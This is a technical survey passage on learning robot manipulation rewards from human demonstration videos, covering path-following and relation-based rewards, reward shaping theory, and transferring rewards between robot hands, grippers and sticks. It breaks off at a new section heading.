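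*Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (Hong and Zhang, 2026) uses a network to predict an entire path before the robot starts practising. The network learns from two collections of recordings with labelled hand and object poses. It takes the object's shape and the last ten poses of the hand and object, predicts the next pose of both, then uses that prediction as input for the one after. This gives the robot a path even for an object or starting position that no one has demonstrated.

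The robot then practises in simulation with a reward in four parts. One part rewards following the predicted motion of the hand, one rewards following the predicted motion of the object, one rewards touching the object with the thumb and at least one other finger, and one is a large bonus for success. The object-following part is

R_o = exp(−e_pos) + exp(−e_rot),

where e_pos is the error in position and e_rot the error in rotation. If these are in metres and radians, being 10 cm off lowers the first term only from 1 to about 0.90, whereas the same error in Human2Sim2Robot lowers the reward to 0.05. The predicted path is thus a loose guide, which makes sense for a path that may be wrong.

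Hong and Zhang removed each part of the reward in turn while training robots to grasp five objects. Without the object-following part, the robots needed far more practice to reach a given success rate, even though they were still rewarded for following the hand. The object's motion must therefore have added something the hand's motion didn't provide. Without the contact part, training became unstable and success rates fell. The researchers did not test the object-following part without the hand-following part.

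In a broader test, they replaced both following parts with a simple reward for bringing the palm to the object:

| Simulated task | Reaching reward | Following rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp objects from the training recordings | 37% | 90% |
| Grasp other objects | 42% | 86% |
| Turn the lid or hinged part of objects from the recordings | 0% | 79% |
| Do the same with everyday objects | 0% | 53% |
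| Grasp past an obstacle of a familiar shape | 58% | 57% |
| Grasp past a 3D-printed obstacle | 63% | 74% |

Rewards for following a path made the largest difference for hinged objects, where few motions work, so a robot is unlikely to find one by chance. They made little or no difference when an obstacle stood in the way. The researchers switched off these rewards wherever the predicted hand would have hit the obstacle, so the robots had less of a path to follow. The obstacle results warrant some caution because the reaching reward did better with an obstacle than without one, which suggests the tasks differed in other ways too.

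### The cost of following one path

A robot trained on one recorded path learns that path, including the parts that suited only the demonstrator. In the mug example, suppose the person lifts the mug 10 cm above the table on the way to the coaster. The stick can only push, so the mug would be 10 cm too low, d would be 0.30 m, and the simulator would end the attempt before the mug reached the coaster. The problem also affects robots more capable than the demonstrator. A robot with a suction cup could lift the plate straight off the table, but a reward for the full path would penalise it for not tilting the plate first.

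The path also ends at a fixed place. Lum and colleagues vary where the object starts but not the recorded goals, which is equivalent to using the absolute-position metric from Hertfordshire. This caused no problems in their experiments because the box, saucepan and rack never moved. If someone moved the coaster, the robot would carry the mug to where the coaster used to be. Shifting the whole motion along with the object only partly helps. When Guzey and colleagues did this with HuDOR's trained policies over a larger area, the robot picked up and held the bread in 15 of 20 trials but completed the music-box task in only 7 of 18.

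Training a policy for each new path takes hours. *SimToolReal* (Kedia, Lum and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single policy to move many computer-generated tools, each made of a simple handle and head, to random poses. The reward increases only when the tool gets closer to the current goal than it has been before, so the robot gains nothing by hovering nearby. After training, the policy receives a tool's path from a human video as a series of goals, so a new video requires no retraining. In 120 real trials on 24 tasks with 12 tools, the policy made 37% more progress than methods that copied the hand or kept a fixed grasp. It also matched policies trained for one particular tool and task.

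In *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow a policy becomes when it practises on one recording, which they call being "bound to the reference". For each of 12 objects, they trained a simulated hand on one clip of a few seconds and tested it on that clip, on two similar clips, and on series of ten random goals. Some policies practised only on the recorded motion, some only on goals moved away from it, and some on both. For the clips, they measured how much of the motion the hand completed before the object was more than 5 cm or 20 degrees off.

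| Practice | Same clip | Similar clips | Random goals reached | All ten goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded motion only | 97.5% | 31.8% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Goals off the path only | 8.5% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Both | 96.7% | 80.0% | 51.8% | 27.1% |

Practice on the recorded motion included rewards for matching the human's wrist and fingers as well as the object, so the first row overstates how much an object's path alone would restrict a robot. Adding goals off the path lowered progress on the original clip by less than one percentage point and more than doubled it on similar clips. Practice on those goals alone failed almost completely, partly because the robot got no reward for the object until it reached a goal. Kedia and colleagues' policy, which is rewarded for each step closer to a goal, reached 44.6% of the random goals after further training on each object.

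## Rewarding relations between objects instead of exact positions

A robot that follows a recorded path also reproduces the positions in the recording. Dex-One2Many, the October 2026 system by Lee and colleagues, discards the path and keeps only which relations between objects formed and in what order. In the mug example, the reward doesn't specify where the mug and coaster are, how the fingers hold the mug, or which route the mug takes.

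This freedom makes learning harder. A recorded path gives the robot a nearby target at every moment, while the relation "on the coaster" is false until the task is almost finished. Much of the system is designed to compensate for this missing guidance.

### From one video to seven stages

In one of the five demonstration videos, a person uses a brush to sweep a toy cat into a dustpan. The vision-language model returns three relations in order: grasp(hand, brush), contact(brush, toy) and inside(toy, dustpan). There are seven stages in total: an opening stage with no relations, then an approach phase, marked "pre", and a completed stage for each relation. Relations that already hold stay in the graph, so the later stages contain several.

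| Stage | Relations in the graph | What the new relation rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing |
| 2 | pre-grasp(hand, brush) | Bringing the fingertips closer to the brush's handle |
| 3 | grasp(hand, brush) | Gripping the brush firmly and lifting it |
| 4 | grasp(hand, brush), pre-contact(brush, toy) | Bringing the bristles closer to the toy, facing the right way |
| 5 | grasp(hand, brush), contact(brush, toy) | The same, until they touch |
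| 6 | grasp(hand, brush), contact(brush, toy), pre-inside(toy, dustpan) | Bringing the toy closer to the inside of the dustpan |
| 7 | grasp(hand, brush), contact(brush, toy), inside(toy, dustpan) | The same, plus a bonus for success |

The graphs contain no coordinates from the video, so the same seven stages apply wherever the brush, toy and dustpan happen to lie.

### Turning relations into numbers

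Most of the relations correspond to a distance. For "inside", it is the distance from a reference point on the toy to a box that represents the dustpan's interior. The reward at each step is

r = max(d* − d, 0),

where d is the current distance and d* is the smallest distance reached earlier in the attempt. SimToolReal rewards progress in the same way. If the toy's distance from the dustpan goes from 20 cm to 15, 18 and then 12, the rewards are 5, 0 and 3. They add up to 8, the total improvement, so a slow robot and a fast one earn the same undiscounted total for bringing the toy equally close. The robot also keeps what it has earned if it later knocks the toy away.

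A grip has no such distance, so Lee and colleagues measure it through contact wrenches, the combinations of force and torque that the fingers can apply to the brush. The software samples B directions of force and torque and calculates the support σⱼ that the contacts provide in each. The grasp reward is

r_grasp = (1/B) Σ [σⱼ > ε] + [at least two fingers touch] · max(Q, 0),

where ε is a threshold, Q is the smallest of the σⱼ, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

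Here is an example with only four directions and a threshold of 0.1. If the hand presses on the brush, the supports might be 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. Half of them exceed the threshold and the smallest is negative, so the reward is 0.5. If two fingers close round the handle and the supports are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, all of them exceed the threshold and the smallest is 0.2, so the reward is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Lee and colleagues added the part with Q because a robot could otherwise earn a good score by pushing the brush against the toy without picking the brush up.

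The reward for the whole task is

r = r_up to grasp + H · r_after grasp + r_success + r_reg,

where r_reg penalises large actions and fast joint movements. H is 1 if at least two fingers touch the brush, Q is positive and the brush is more than 5 cm above its starting height. Otherwise it is 0, and moving the toy towards the dustpan earns no progress reward. The same rule would apply to the mug. A robot hand that slid the mug along the table would earn nothing for its progress, even though the mug would end up on the coaster.

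The success bonus is less strict because the formula doesn't multiply it by H, and the test for success checks only whether the toy is inside the dustpan. As written, a robot that flicked the toy in with a finger would still get the bonus, so the reward encourages using the brush but doesn't require it.

### Practising from the middle of the task

A robot hand moving at random will almost never pick up a brush, let alone sweep something into a dustpan with it. The software therefore also uses the stage graphs to generate starting positions for practice. For stage 5, it places the toy on the table, then the brush with its bristles touching the toy, then the hand on the handle, and then the dustpan in any free space.

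A program called Dexonomy generates the grasps from a catalogue of 33 types. Some grasps that are good for lifting fail later because the fingers hit the container, so the software tries each type in every stage that needs a grasp and keeps the four that work most often. It then simulates each starting position for six seconds and discards it if the robot hits something, the objects don't come to rest, or the hand drops the brush. It builds the stages backwards from the goal, so every starting position has a workable next stage. This produces 10,000 starting positions per stage, and each practice attempt begins from one of them.

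The idea of practising from varied starting positions comes partly from *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which left open whether it would work for many-fingered hands. Lee and colleagues tested how much the varied starts and other parts of their system matter by removing them one at a time and running the simulated sweeping task. They measured success on complete attempts that began with an empty hand.

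| Version | Success after 2,000 training updates |
|---|---|
| Full system | Over 90% |
| No starts from intermediate stages | About 16% |
| No finger-closing command at the start | About 48% |
| No rewards based on relations | 0% |

The finger-closing command keeps the hand squeezing when an attempt starts with the brush already in its grip. Without it, the brush often slipped.

The last row shows that without the relation-based rewards, the robot never learned to complete the task from the beginning, even though many practice attempts started close to success. To learn this task, the robot therefore needed a measure of how close each relation was to becoming true, not just whether it was true.

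The policy also needed a lot of practice. It trained in 49,152 parallel simulations, where 2,000 updates amount to about ten years of simulated experience, compared with roughly one year for Human2Sim2Robot. With half or a quarter as many simulations, success stayed below 25% after the same number of updates, although those runs also had proportionally less experience. The tasks and hands differ too much for a direct comparison with Human2Sim2Robot, but a robot would plausibly need more practice to handle many arrangements instead of one.

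### Results in new positions

The real-world tests used a UR3 arm and a robot hand with 20 joints. Besides sweeping, the tasks were putting a plush toy in a pot, putting a can in a bucket, pressing a stamp onto paper, and hammering a peg into a block. For each task and method, the researchers planned 10 trials with the objects and goal placed as in the video and 20 with different starting and goal positions. (A hardware failure prevented one of the experiments.)

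They compared Dex-One2Many with two methods that follow the demonstration more closely. Do as I Do converts the human hand's motion into robot motion, and CHORD rewards the robot for reproducing the object's recorded motion, with extra guidance about contact forces.

| Method | New positions, simulation | New positions, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dex-One2Many | 85–100% | 60–85% |
| The two comparison methods | At most 15% | At most 15% |

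On the real robot, these percentages mean that Dex-One2Many succeeded in 12 to 17 of 20 trials and the other two in no more than 3. It averaged 75%, 71 percentage points above the better of the other two. With the objects positioned as in the video, it still led by 6.5 points, so discarding the path didn't make the robot worse at the original arrangement.

The large gap in new positions is good evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of rewarding relations. The comparison methods train around a single recording, whereas Dex-One2Many practises with objects all over the workspace. More varied practice for the comparison methods might have closed part of the gap, as it did for Kuang and colleagues' policies. A more direct test would give a path-following reward the same variety of starting positions and goals. Lee and colleagues also didn't test SimToolReal, because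 it needs the tool's path as an input during the task.

"New" also means only new positions. Each policy handles one task with the objects it trained on. However, the researchers reused the task graphs for four combinations of arm and hand in simulation.

### How much of the video to keep

Lee and colleagues present their relations as a middle ground between replaying one motion and leaving the task underspecified. Whether this works depends on what the demonstrator cared about.

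Suppose a person packs a paper bag by putting in a tub of soup, the right way up, and then placing a bread roll on top. The tub would leak if it weren't upright, and it would crush the roll if it went in second. The bag's position doesn't matter. Here is how three kinds of reward would treat four outcomes if each reward worked perfectly.

| Outcome | What the person wants | Recorded path | Relations in order | Final relations only |
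|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed exactly as in the video | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Packed the same way, bag 30 cm to the left | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Tub upside down | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Roll first, tub on top | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The ordered relations work for the bag and the roll but not for the tub. The "inside" test uses a single reference point on the object, which can be in the bag whichever way up the tub is. Both orientations therefore satisfy the relation equally, and the reward does not favor the one in the video.

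Order can cause the opposite mistake. If the person packs two identical tins, either could go in first, but the graph would preserve the order shown in the video. A robot that found the second tin easier to reach would still have to pack the other one first. A single video can't show whether its order is essential or accidental, just as it couldn't show which of the Hertfordshire metrics the demonstrator had in mind.

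A reward can sometimes leave out a requirement because the surroundings enforce it. In a recycling task from *ReKep*, a system described below, the bin's opening is so narrow that a can fits only when upright. A reward for "inside" would then be enough to rule out a can on its side, although the robot would still have to discover the right orientation. With a wide paper bag, the same reward would also accept a can on its side.

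### Writing the relations as code

A language model could add the tub's orientation by writing new relations instead of choosing them from a list. *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to write relations as short Python functions, based on an instruction and a picture of the scene rather than a demonstration video. Vision software first marks numbered points on the objects, and each function turns the 3D positions of some of these points into a penalty. The relation holds if the penalty is zero or less.

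For the tub, take two points on its side, one directly above the other when it is upright. A suitable cost would be

f = cos 10° − (z_top − z_bottom) / ‖p_top − p_bottom‖,

where p is a point's position and z is its height. For an upright tub, the fraction is 1 and f is about −0.02, so the relation holds. For an upside-down tub, the fraction is −1 and f is about 1.98. Any tilt of more than 10 degrees makes f positive.

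ReKep also separates relations that must hold at the end of a stage from those that must hold throughout it. In its tea-pouring task, the spout must be above the cup at the end of the second stage, and the teapot must stay upright throughout that stage. Dex-One2Many has no relation for keeping an object upright while it moves. ReKep gives its functions to a solver rather than using them as rewards. The solver looks for movements that satisfy them and updates its plan about ten times a second, so the robot doesn't need to practise.

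Huang and colleagues tested seven tasks with ten trials each. The robots succeeded in 44.3% of trials with automatically written functions and 68.6% with human-written ones. The rest of the system was the same, so the difference suggests how often the automatic specification was at fault. In tea pouring, the robots succeeded in 3 of 10 trials with automatic functions and 8 of 10 with human-written ones, even though the prompt used pouring tea as an example and stated that the teapot must stay upright. Common errors included missing points and functions that referred to the wrong points. The automatic method couldn't produce a complete set of correct functions for preparing a breakfast tray, a ten-stage task, so the researchers had to write them.

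*A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation* (2025) brings this approach closer to Dex-One2Many. A vision-language model again writes code based on marked points, but here the code defines a reward used to train a policy in simulation.

*Video2Policy* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary internet videos and uses GPT-4o to write the reward, the test for success and the rules for placing objects at the start. The code can use any object state in the simulator, such as position, size or speed. GPT-4o writes eight rewards, the robot practises with each, and GPT-4o revises the best one using the training records. This repeats for five to eight rounds. On three tasks, success averaged 87% with the revisions and 48% without them, so GPT-4o rarely wrote the best reward at the first attempt.

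Video2Policy averaged 88% success across twelve simulated tasks, compared with 71% for Eureka, a similar method that doesn't use the video. The researchers also used 100 videos to train a general policy for lifting objects, which succeeded in 72% of simulated attempts with new objects and 47% of attempts on a real robot.

The video contributes less than readers might infer from these figures. GPT-4o receives the objects' poses from only the first and last frames, so it has to rely on the written task description for anything that happens in between. For throwing garlic into a bowl, it used the description to add a reward for the garlic's speed towards the bowl. When it received the caption but no information from the video, the average on the three tasks was still 75%.

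A model that is free to write any code can also leave out requirements. In one example, where the task is to put a fork in a storage box, GPT-4o's test for success checks that the fork is within 1 cm of the box's centre horizontally and at the right height. It doesn't check which way the fork points, although the simulator could have supplied this. The "inside" relation in Dex-One2Many has the same gap, but only because its list of relations has no way to express orientation. Ye and colleagues also found that the generated tests could be overconfident compared with human-written tests.

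### When the needed relation is missing

Dex-One2Many defines the possible relations, and the language model selects from them. For changes during a task, the options are grasp, contact, on top, inside and seat (pressing one object firmly into another, like a cork into a bottle).

If a task needs a relation that isn't on the list, the model can only leave it out or use the closest one available. For the soup tub, it would presumably return "inside". The researchers would get no warning, because "inside" is a valid answer and the output format has no field for requirements the list doesn't cover. They could add "upright" themselves, but they would have to define how to measure it, when it counts as satisfied, and how to place objects so that it holds at the start of practice.

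A system can also propose relations and test whether they are useful. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) gave a vision-language model pictures from a few demonstrations and asked it for candidate relations, such as "no objects on top of the table". A search then kept a small set that helped a planner combine skills the robot already had. In one test, a robot had to clear an obstacle off a table before wiping it. The system could discover that requirement, but people still have to supply the relations that describe the goal, such as the soup ending up upright.

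Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, infer requirements from the demonstrated motion without a language model. They assume demonstrators move objects roughly as little as the task allows, so a detour is evidence that something ruled out the direct route. Their method looks for limits that would explain the motion, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle or a maximum tilt.

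The possible limits again come from a fixed family. For orientation, the method takes a line between two points on an object and measures how well it aligns with a vertical or horizontal axis:

alignment = (v · e / ‖v‖)²,

where v is the vector from one point to the other and e is a vector of length 1 along the axis. Because of the square, a tub that is perfectly upright and one that is upside down both score 1. If the limit applies throughout the movement, a tub that starts upright can't turn over, because it would have to pass through a sideways position that scores 0. But the limit would accept a tub that was upside down from the start. It also can't express a requirement such as keeping the lid closed, unless that happens to show up as a distance or an angle between the tracked points.

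## Using the same reward on a robot body absent from the videos

Suppose a lab has a reward based on videos of people moving mugs and wants to use it on a robot with a suction cup. The reward has to correctly score scenes that the suction cup produces, and the suction cup has to be able to produce scenes that score well. Either condition can hold without the other. "The mug is on the top shelf" means the same for every robot, but a robot that can only push things along a table with a stick will never get the reward because it can't lift the mug. Conversely, a learned reward might give low scores to a capable robot because its gripper looks nothing like a hand.

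A robot with a new body can reuse the reward, which specifies the task, but it normally has to learn the policy again. Zakka and colleagues describe the learning problem as a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the rules by which actions change states) and a reward. A new body changes all of these except the reward.

### When a reward stays correct under new dynamics

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) studied when a reward inferred from demonstrations remains correct after the dynamics change. The method trains a classifier to tell the demonstrations from the robot's attempts and derives the reward from that classifier.

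The difficulty is that many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if one adds the term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to any reward. Here s′ is the next state, and Φ, called the potential, can be any function that gives each state a number. Demonstrations alone can't show whether an inferred reward contains such a term.

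The shaping term becomes a problem if the learned reward depends on the action instead of its result. The term then has the form γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), where T(s, a) is the state that action a led to under the old dynamics. Suppose the original robot always moved the mug 5 cm closer to the coaster when it pushed forward. The learned reward might then depend on the push itself, so a new robot with a slippery tip could push, leave the mug where it was, and still receive the reward.

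Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward avoids this problem under certain conditions. The true and learned rewards must both depend only on the state, and the learned reward must lead to the correct best policy under the original dynamics. The dynamics must also link all the states. Two states are linked if the robot can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The learned reward then equals the true reward plus a constant, so it stays correct under any dynamics.

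The mug example shows roughly why. If the robot can either leave the mug 20 cm from the coaster or move it to 18 cm, the added term F would normally depend on which it does. A reward that depends only on the current state can't include that difference, so Φ must be the same at 20 cm and 18 cm. Repeating the argument along the chain of links shows that Φ is the same everywhere, so only a constant can be added.

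The proof uses a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness. Its best policy tries every action some of the time, and how often it picks each one shows how much worse the alternatives are. A few videos of people succeeding contain much less information.

Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward which stays correct under all dynamics must depend only on the state, but this is too strong if taken literally. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that adding a potential-based term is safe under arbitrary dynamics, and such a term can depend on the next state, provided it is the one the robot actually reaches. In practice, the reward should therefore depend on what happens rather than on the command that was supposed to cause it. Object-centric rewards do this, provided that a reward with a timetable treats time as part of the state.

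In one experiment, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained with the learned reward turned the robot to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average, compared with −58.8 for the old policy on the damaged body and 315.5 for a policy trained with the true reward. Both newly trained policies had the same damaged body, so the body alone can't explain the gap between their scores. The learned reward was good enough to train a new way of moving, but it didn't work as well as the true reward.

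### A path that only one body can follow

The theorem applies when the dynamics change but the states and actions stay the same, so it doesn't cover replacing a hand with a gripper, which has different joints and commands. The abstraction map φ helps because both bodies can share a scene description, such as the position of the mug. But the two bodies may not be able to reach the same scenes, or reach them in the same order.

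The theorem also concerns a learned reward that matches the true one in every state. If the person only wanted the mug on the coaster, a reward for following a recorded path doesn't match the true reward, though it produces the right result for bodies that can follow the path.

Suppose a wooden strip 5 cm high lies across the table between the mug and the coaster. The demonstrator lifts the mug 10 cm, carries it over the strip and puts it down. A gripper can do the same, but a stick has to push the mug around the end of the strip, through a point 30 cm to the side. The stick can move the mug at most 12 cm per step.

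This example uses the reward from Human2Sim2Robot, which compares the mug's pose with its recorded pose at each moment. If the mug doesn't turn, an error of e cm gives a reward of exp(−0.3e). The positions below list three distances in centimetres: towards the coaster, to the side, and up.

| Moment | Recorded position | Gripper follows the path | Stick pushes the mug up to the strip | Stick starts going round |
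|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 10) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | (15, 0, 10) | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 3 | (30, 0, 10) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | (30, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 5.00 | 1.09 | 1.01 |

The stick earns more reward by getting stuck at the strip than by taking the only route that works. It would need two more steps to reach the coaster, but the recording ends before then. Removing the timetable, as X-Sim does, wouldn't be enough if one of the goals is a mug in mid-air, because the stick could never move on to the next goal.

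A reward equal to minus the distance from the mug to the coaster works for both bodies. While the mug is stuck against the strip, the stick loses 19 per step. The detour loses more at first, up to 31 per step, but the mug reaches the coaster at the sixth step. After six steps the totals are about −114 for the stuck mug and −113 for the detour, and from then on the detour loses nothing. The stick therefore does better by going round if its attempts last long enough and the discount factor isn't too low.

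### Scoring recordings of a new body

The most direct way to test whether a reward still measures the same thing on a new body is to score recordings of that body without training a policy. Zakka and colleagues did this with XIRL, their image-based measure of progress, in X-MAGICAL, a 2D simulation they created. Its bodies are a short, a medium and a long stick, and a round gripper with two movable arms. They learned a reward from every body except the short stick, then plotted it for one successful and one failed attempt by the short stick. The learned reward followed the true reward closely in both.

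*GenFlowRL* (2025) reports a similar test on a real robot arm. The researchers recorded five human demonstrations for each of four tasks, including pouring and folding, and derived a reward from the objects' motion. They then had the arm carry out motions matching the demonstrations. The reward rose steadily, which is encouraging, but a reward that simply increased with time would have done the same. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* makes the same criticism of benchmarks that contain only steady, successful demonstrations.

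Tests of general reward models use more varied recordings. *Robometer* (2026) uses 976 recordings of six robot bodies, three of which were absent from its model's training data. *RoboValue* (2026) replaces one pair of robot arms with another while keeping the tasks and surroundings the same. On one of its measures, RoboFAC-7B scored at least 48% on all 13 tasks with the new arms, while RoboReward-8B scored 0% on five of those tasks. These models judge whole images, so their results are weak evidence about rewards that exclude the robot, but the *RoboValue* design would also work for testing those rewards.

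### Training a new body with the reward

In X-MAGICAL's sweeping task, a body has to push three blocks into a marked zone. All four bodies can turn and move forwards or backwards, and the gripper can also open and close. The long stick can sweep all three blocks at once, while the gripper often handles them one at a time and takes 2.3 times as long on average.

Kumar and colleagues learned rewards from three of the bodies and used them to train the fourth. They learned the rewards in standard scenes, where only the blocks' positions varied, but trained the new body in scenes where colours and other aspects of appearance varied too. The gripper reached a success rate of 0.58 with GraphIRL, which uses object boxes, and 0.35 with XIRL. The long stick reached 0.99 with GraphIRL and 0.56 with XIRL.

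The change of scene probably explains much of GraphIRL's lead, so the lead doesn't show that boxes handle a change of body better. Kumar and colleagues attribute the weaker results of image-based methods to the visual variation. When they learned the rewards in varied scenes and trained the robots in standard ones, GraphIRL did better than the other methods on three of the four bodies.

The gripper's lower score also has two possible explanations. When the gripper is the new body, the reward is learned only from videos of sticks, so it may measure the gripper's progress less accurately. But the gripper also has a harder task, and might have scored lower even with a perfect reward. Training it with the true reward in the same scenes would distinguish between these explanations, as Fu and colleagues did for the damaged four-legged robot.

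*Learn what matters* (2022) describes a harder version of the test, in which the demonstrations come from only one other body. The paper identifies the gripper and the long stick as the most different pair. Its method, UDIL, did better than XIRL, but both learned from exact positions instead of images, so the experiment did not test whether they could recognise an unfamiliar body.

Lee and colleagues tested the relation-based rewards of Dex-One2Many on four combinations of arm and hand in simulation. They kept the task specification the same and trained a separate policy for each combination, then ran 500 attempts per task.

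| Arm and hand | Average success on five tasks |
|---|---|
| UR3 and Wuji 1 | 94.6% |
| UR5e and Sharpa Wave | 96.6% |
| UR5e and Wuji 2 | 96.8% |
| UR5e and Allegro | 96.0% |

The lowest result on any single task was 88.4%. Different hands learned different types of grasp for the same object, which a reward for copying the demonstrator's fingers would have discouraged. The researchers placed objects only where the arm could reach them, which made the test easier. The test therefore shows that these hands can satisfy the relations within reach, but not how much of the table each robot can cover.

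Hong and Zhang, whose study appeared at the AAAI 2026 conference, swapped the Ability, XHand1 and Inspire hands on a real robot and kept the same reward terms and weights for all three. They report consistent performance across the hands, but present the comparison only as a chart. One reward term compares the robot's joint angles with reference angles that the researchers calculate separately for each hand, so the same formula rewarded different movements depending on the hand.

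Mandi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *DexMachina*, provide better evidence that some bodies find a reward harder to earn than others. They trained pairs of simulated robot hands to make objects with moving parts, such as a notebook and a waffle iron, follow recorded paths. The main part of the reward is

r = exp(−β₁d_pos) · exp(−β₂d_rot) · exp(−β₃d_ang),

where the three errors concern the object's position, its rotation and the angle of its hinge. Because the terms are multiplied, a robot can't make up for a closed lid by holding the object in exactly the right place. Smaller rewards encourage it to imitate the person's hand movements and contacts.

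At first, virtual springs pull the object along the path, so the hands can practise the whole sequence without dropping it. As the policy improves, the springs weaken and eventually disappear. In tests with four of the hands, the springs helped much more consistently than adding the hand and contact rewards alone, especially on long sequences.

Mandi and colleagues compared six hands on four long sequences. Large hands with a motor for every joint learned faster and did better in the end. The number of independently movable joints mattered more than whether a hand was human-sized. The Schunk hand, for example, did better on average than two hands of similar size that have fewer motors.

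The hands also used different methods. The XHands closed the notebook as the demonstrator had, with the left hand holding it and the right shutting the cover. The Inspire hands, which are smaller and have fewer motors, were both needed to steady the notebook and close it. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) similarly reports that several hands completed its task, and that those shaped more like human hands moved more like them. But Mandi and colleagues found that the hands with fewer motors looked more like human hands than the larger ones did, yet moved less like them.

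### What the researchers rebuilt for each body

Even if the task reward stays the same, someone has to adapt much of the system around it.

| Part | Example of what depends on the body |
|---|---|
| Robot model and motor control | Hong and Zhang tuned the control settings for each hand; Mandi and colleagues edited some hands' masses and collision shapes |
| Starting pose | Lum and colleagues matched the robot's knuckle and fingertips to the human's |
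| Grasp set | Lee and colleagues generated new grasps for each hand |
| Pairing of fingers | Mandi and colleagues specified by hand which robot finger corresponds to which human one |
| Rewards for hand movements and contacts | Hong and Zhang calculated new reference movements for each hand |
| Approach reward | X-Sim measures the distance from the gripper to the object |
| Policy | All of these researchers trained a new one for each body |

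Some of these parts are easy to replace. Lee and colleagues only had to change the robot model and generate new grasps before training again. Other parts depend on the new body resembling a hand. Hong and Zhang's conversion formula matches five fingertips, so it would need redesigning for a two-finger gripper and has no obvious meaning for a stick.

Lum and colleagues expect Human2Sim2Robot to work with other bodies because nothing in it is specific to their arm and hand, but they tested only that combination and leave simple grippers to future work. The starting pose could cause trouble because their policy for the plate depended on a suitable one, and a stick has no fingertips to align. A designer could choose the stick's starting pose by hand, but that would add information the video didn't supply.

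Body-specific rewards are still common in new systems. *HandMimicX* (2026) combines an object goal with rewards for bringing the fingers to the object, touching it with particular parts of the robot hand, and matching the demonstrator's finger positions. It chooses these parts by estimating where the human hand made contact and transferring those regions to the robot hand. The contact and finger-position rewards can favour a human way of doing the task over one that suits the robot better.

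### When an approach reward is harmless

An approach reward doesn't fit the strict definition of an object-centric reward. But if it takes the form of the term F in Ng and colleagues' theorem, it can guide a robot towards the mug without changing which behaviour is best.

Let Φ be minus the distance in centimetres from the gripper to the mug, and set γ to 1. Moving from 20 cm away to 10 cm away gives a reward of 10, and moving back gives −10, so a robot that goes back and forth gains nothing. If the reward were 10 for each approach but 0 for each retreat, the robot could collect unlimited reward without ever touching the mug. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of this kind to rewards that lack the potential-based form.

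For any γ, the contributions from the intermediate states cancel, so over T steps the discounted terms add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The starting state s₀ is the same whatever the robot does next, so Φ(s₀) doesn't affect how behaviours rank. The final-state term shrinks towards zero in a long attempt if γ is below 1. In a short attempt, the designer can remove it by setting the potential to zero at the end. The ranking of behaviours then depends only on the original reward.

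Each body can therefore have its own potential. For the gripper, Φ could depend on the distance from its jaws to the rim of the mug, and for the stick, on the distance from its tip to the side of the mug facing away from the coaster. Both robots would get useful guidance before contact, and the object-centric reward would still determine the best policy for each.

X-Sim's approach reward, 1 − tanh(k·d_grip), gives a robot reward at every step it stays close to the object. This could discourage the robot from withdrawing after it has finished. Using the same expression as Φ and rewarding only changes in it would remove the incentive to stay.

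Dex-One2Many rewards the robot whenever its distance falls below the smallest so far, d*. If d* counts as part of the state and γ is 1, this is a potential-based reward with Φ = −d*. However, the final value of Φ doesn't cancel, so a robot keeps the reward for reaching towards a handle even if it never picks up the tool.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant, no other change is safe for all dynamics. But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler added rewards without this guarantee. The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, and a robot with limited practice may never find that policy. An approach reward that is unsafe in theory can therefore still be the better choice if it helps the robot learn, but the designer has to check what the robot does.

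### How different the tested bodies were

Most comparisons of robots involve similar bodies. Three of the four robots in X-MAGICAL are sticks that differ only in length. Lee and colleagues, Hong and Zhang, and Mandi and colleagues all compared multi-fingered hands. Their results support moving a reward from one robot hand to another, which is a much smaller change than moving from a hand to a suction cup. X-Sim made a larger change, from human hands in videos to a two-finger gripper, but tested only that type of robot.

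Some recent experiments use more varied bodies to test whether a policy, rather than a reward, can transfer without retraining. *OmniAct* (2026) tests policies on randomly generated robots not seen in training. Its own policy succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 simulated attempts. On the tasks attempted by both this policy and the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, with the same number of steps, the success rates were 64.7% and 41.1%, respectively.

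*GOTT* (2026) reports that a policy trained on three different hands succeeded in 72.1% of attempts on modified hands it had never controlled, about the same as policies trained specially for each one. A policy trained only on the Allegro hand succeeded in 17.2%. Training on different hands helped the policy control new ones, and variety might help a learned reward in the same way. Researchers could test this by training a hand, a gripper and a stick with one reward learned from human videos, then training each again with the true reward to see how well that body can do the task.

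## Tasks that depend on how the effect was produced

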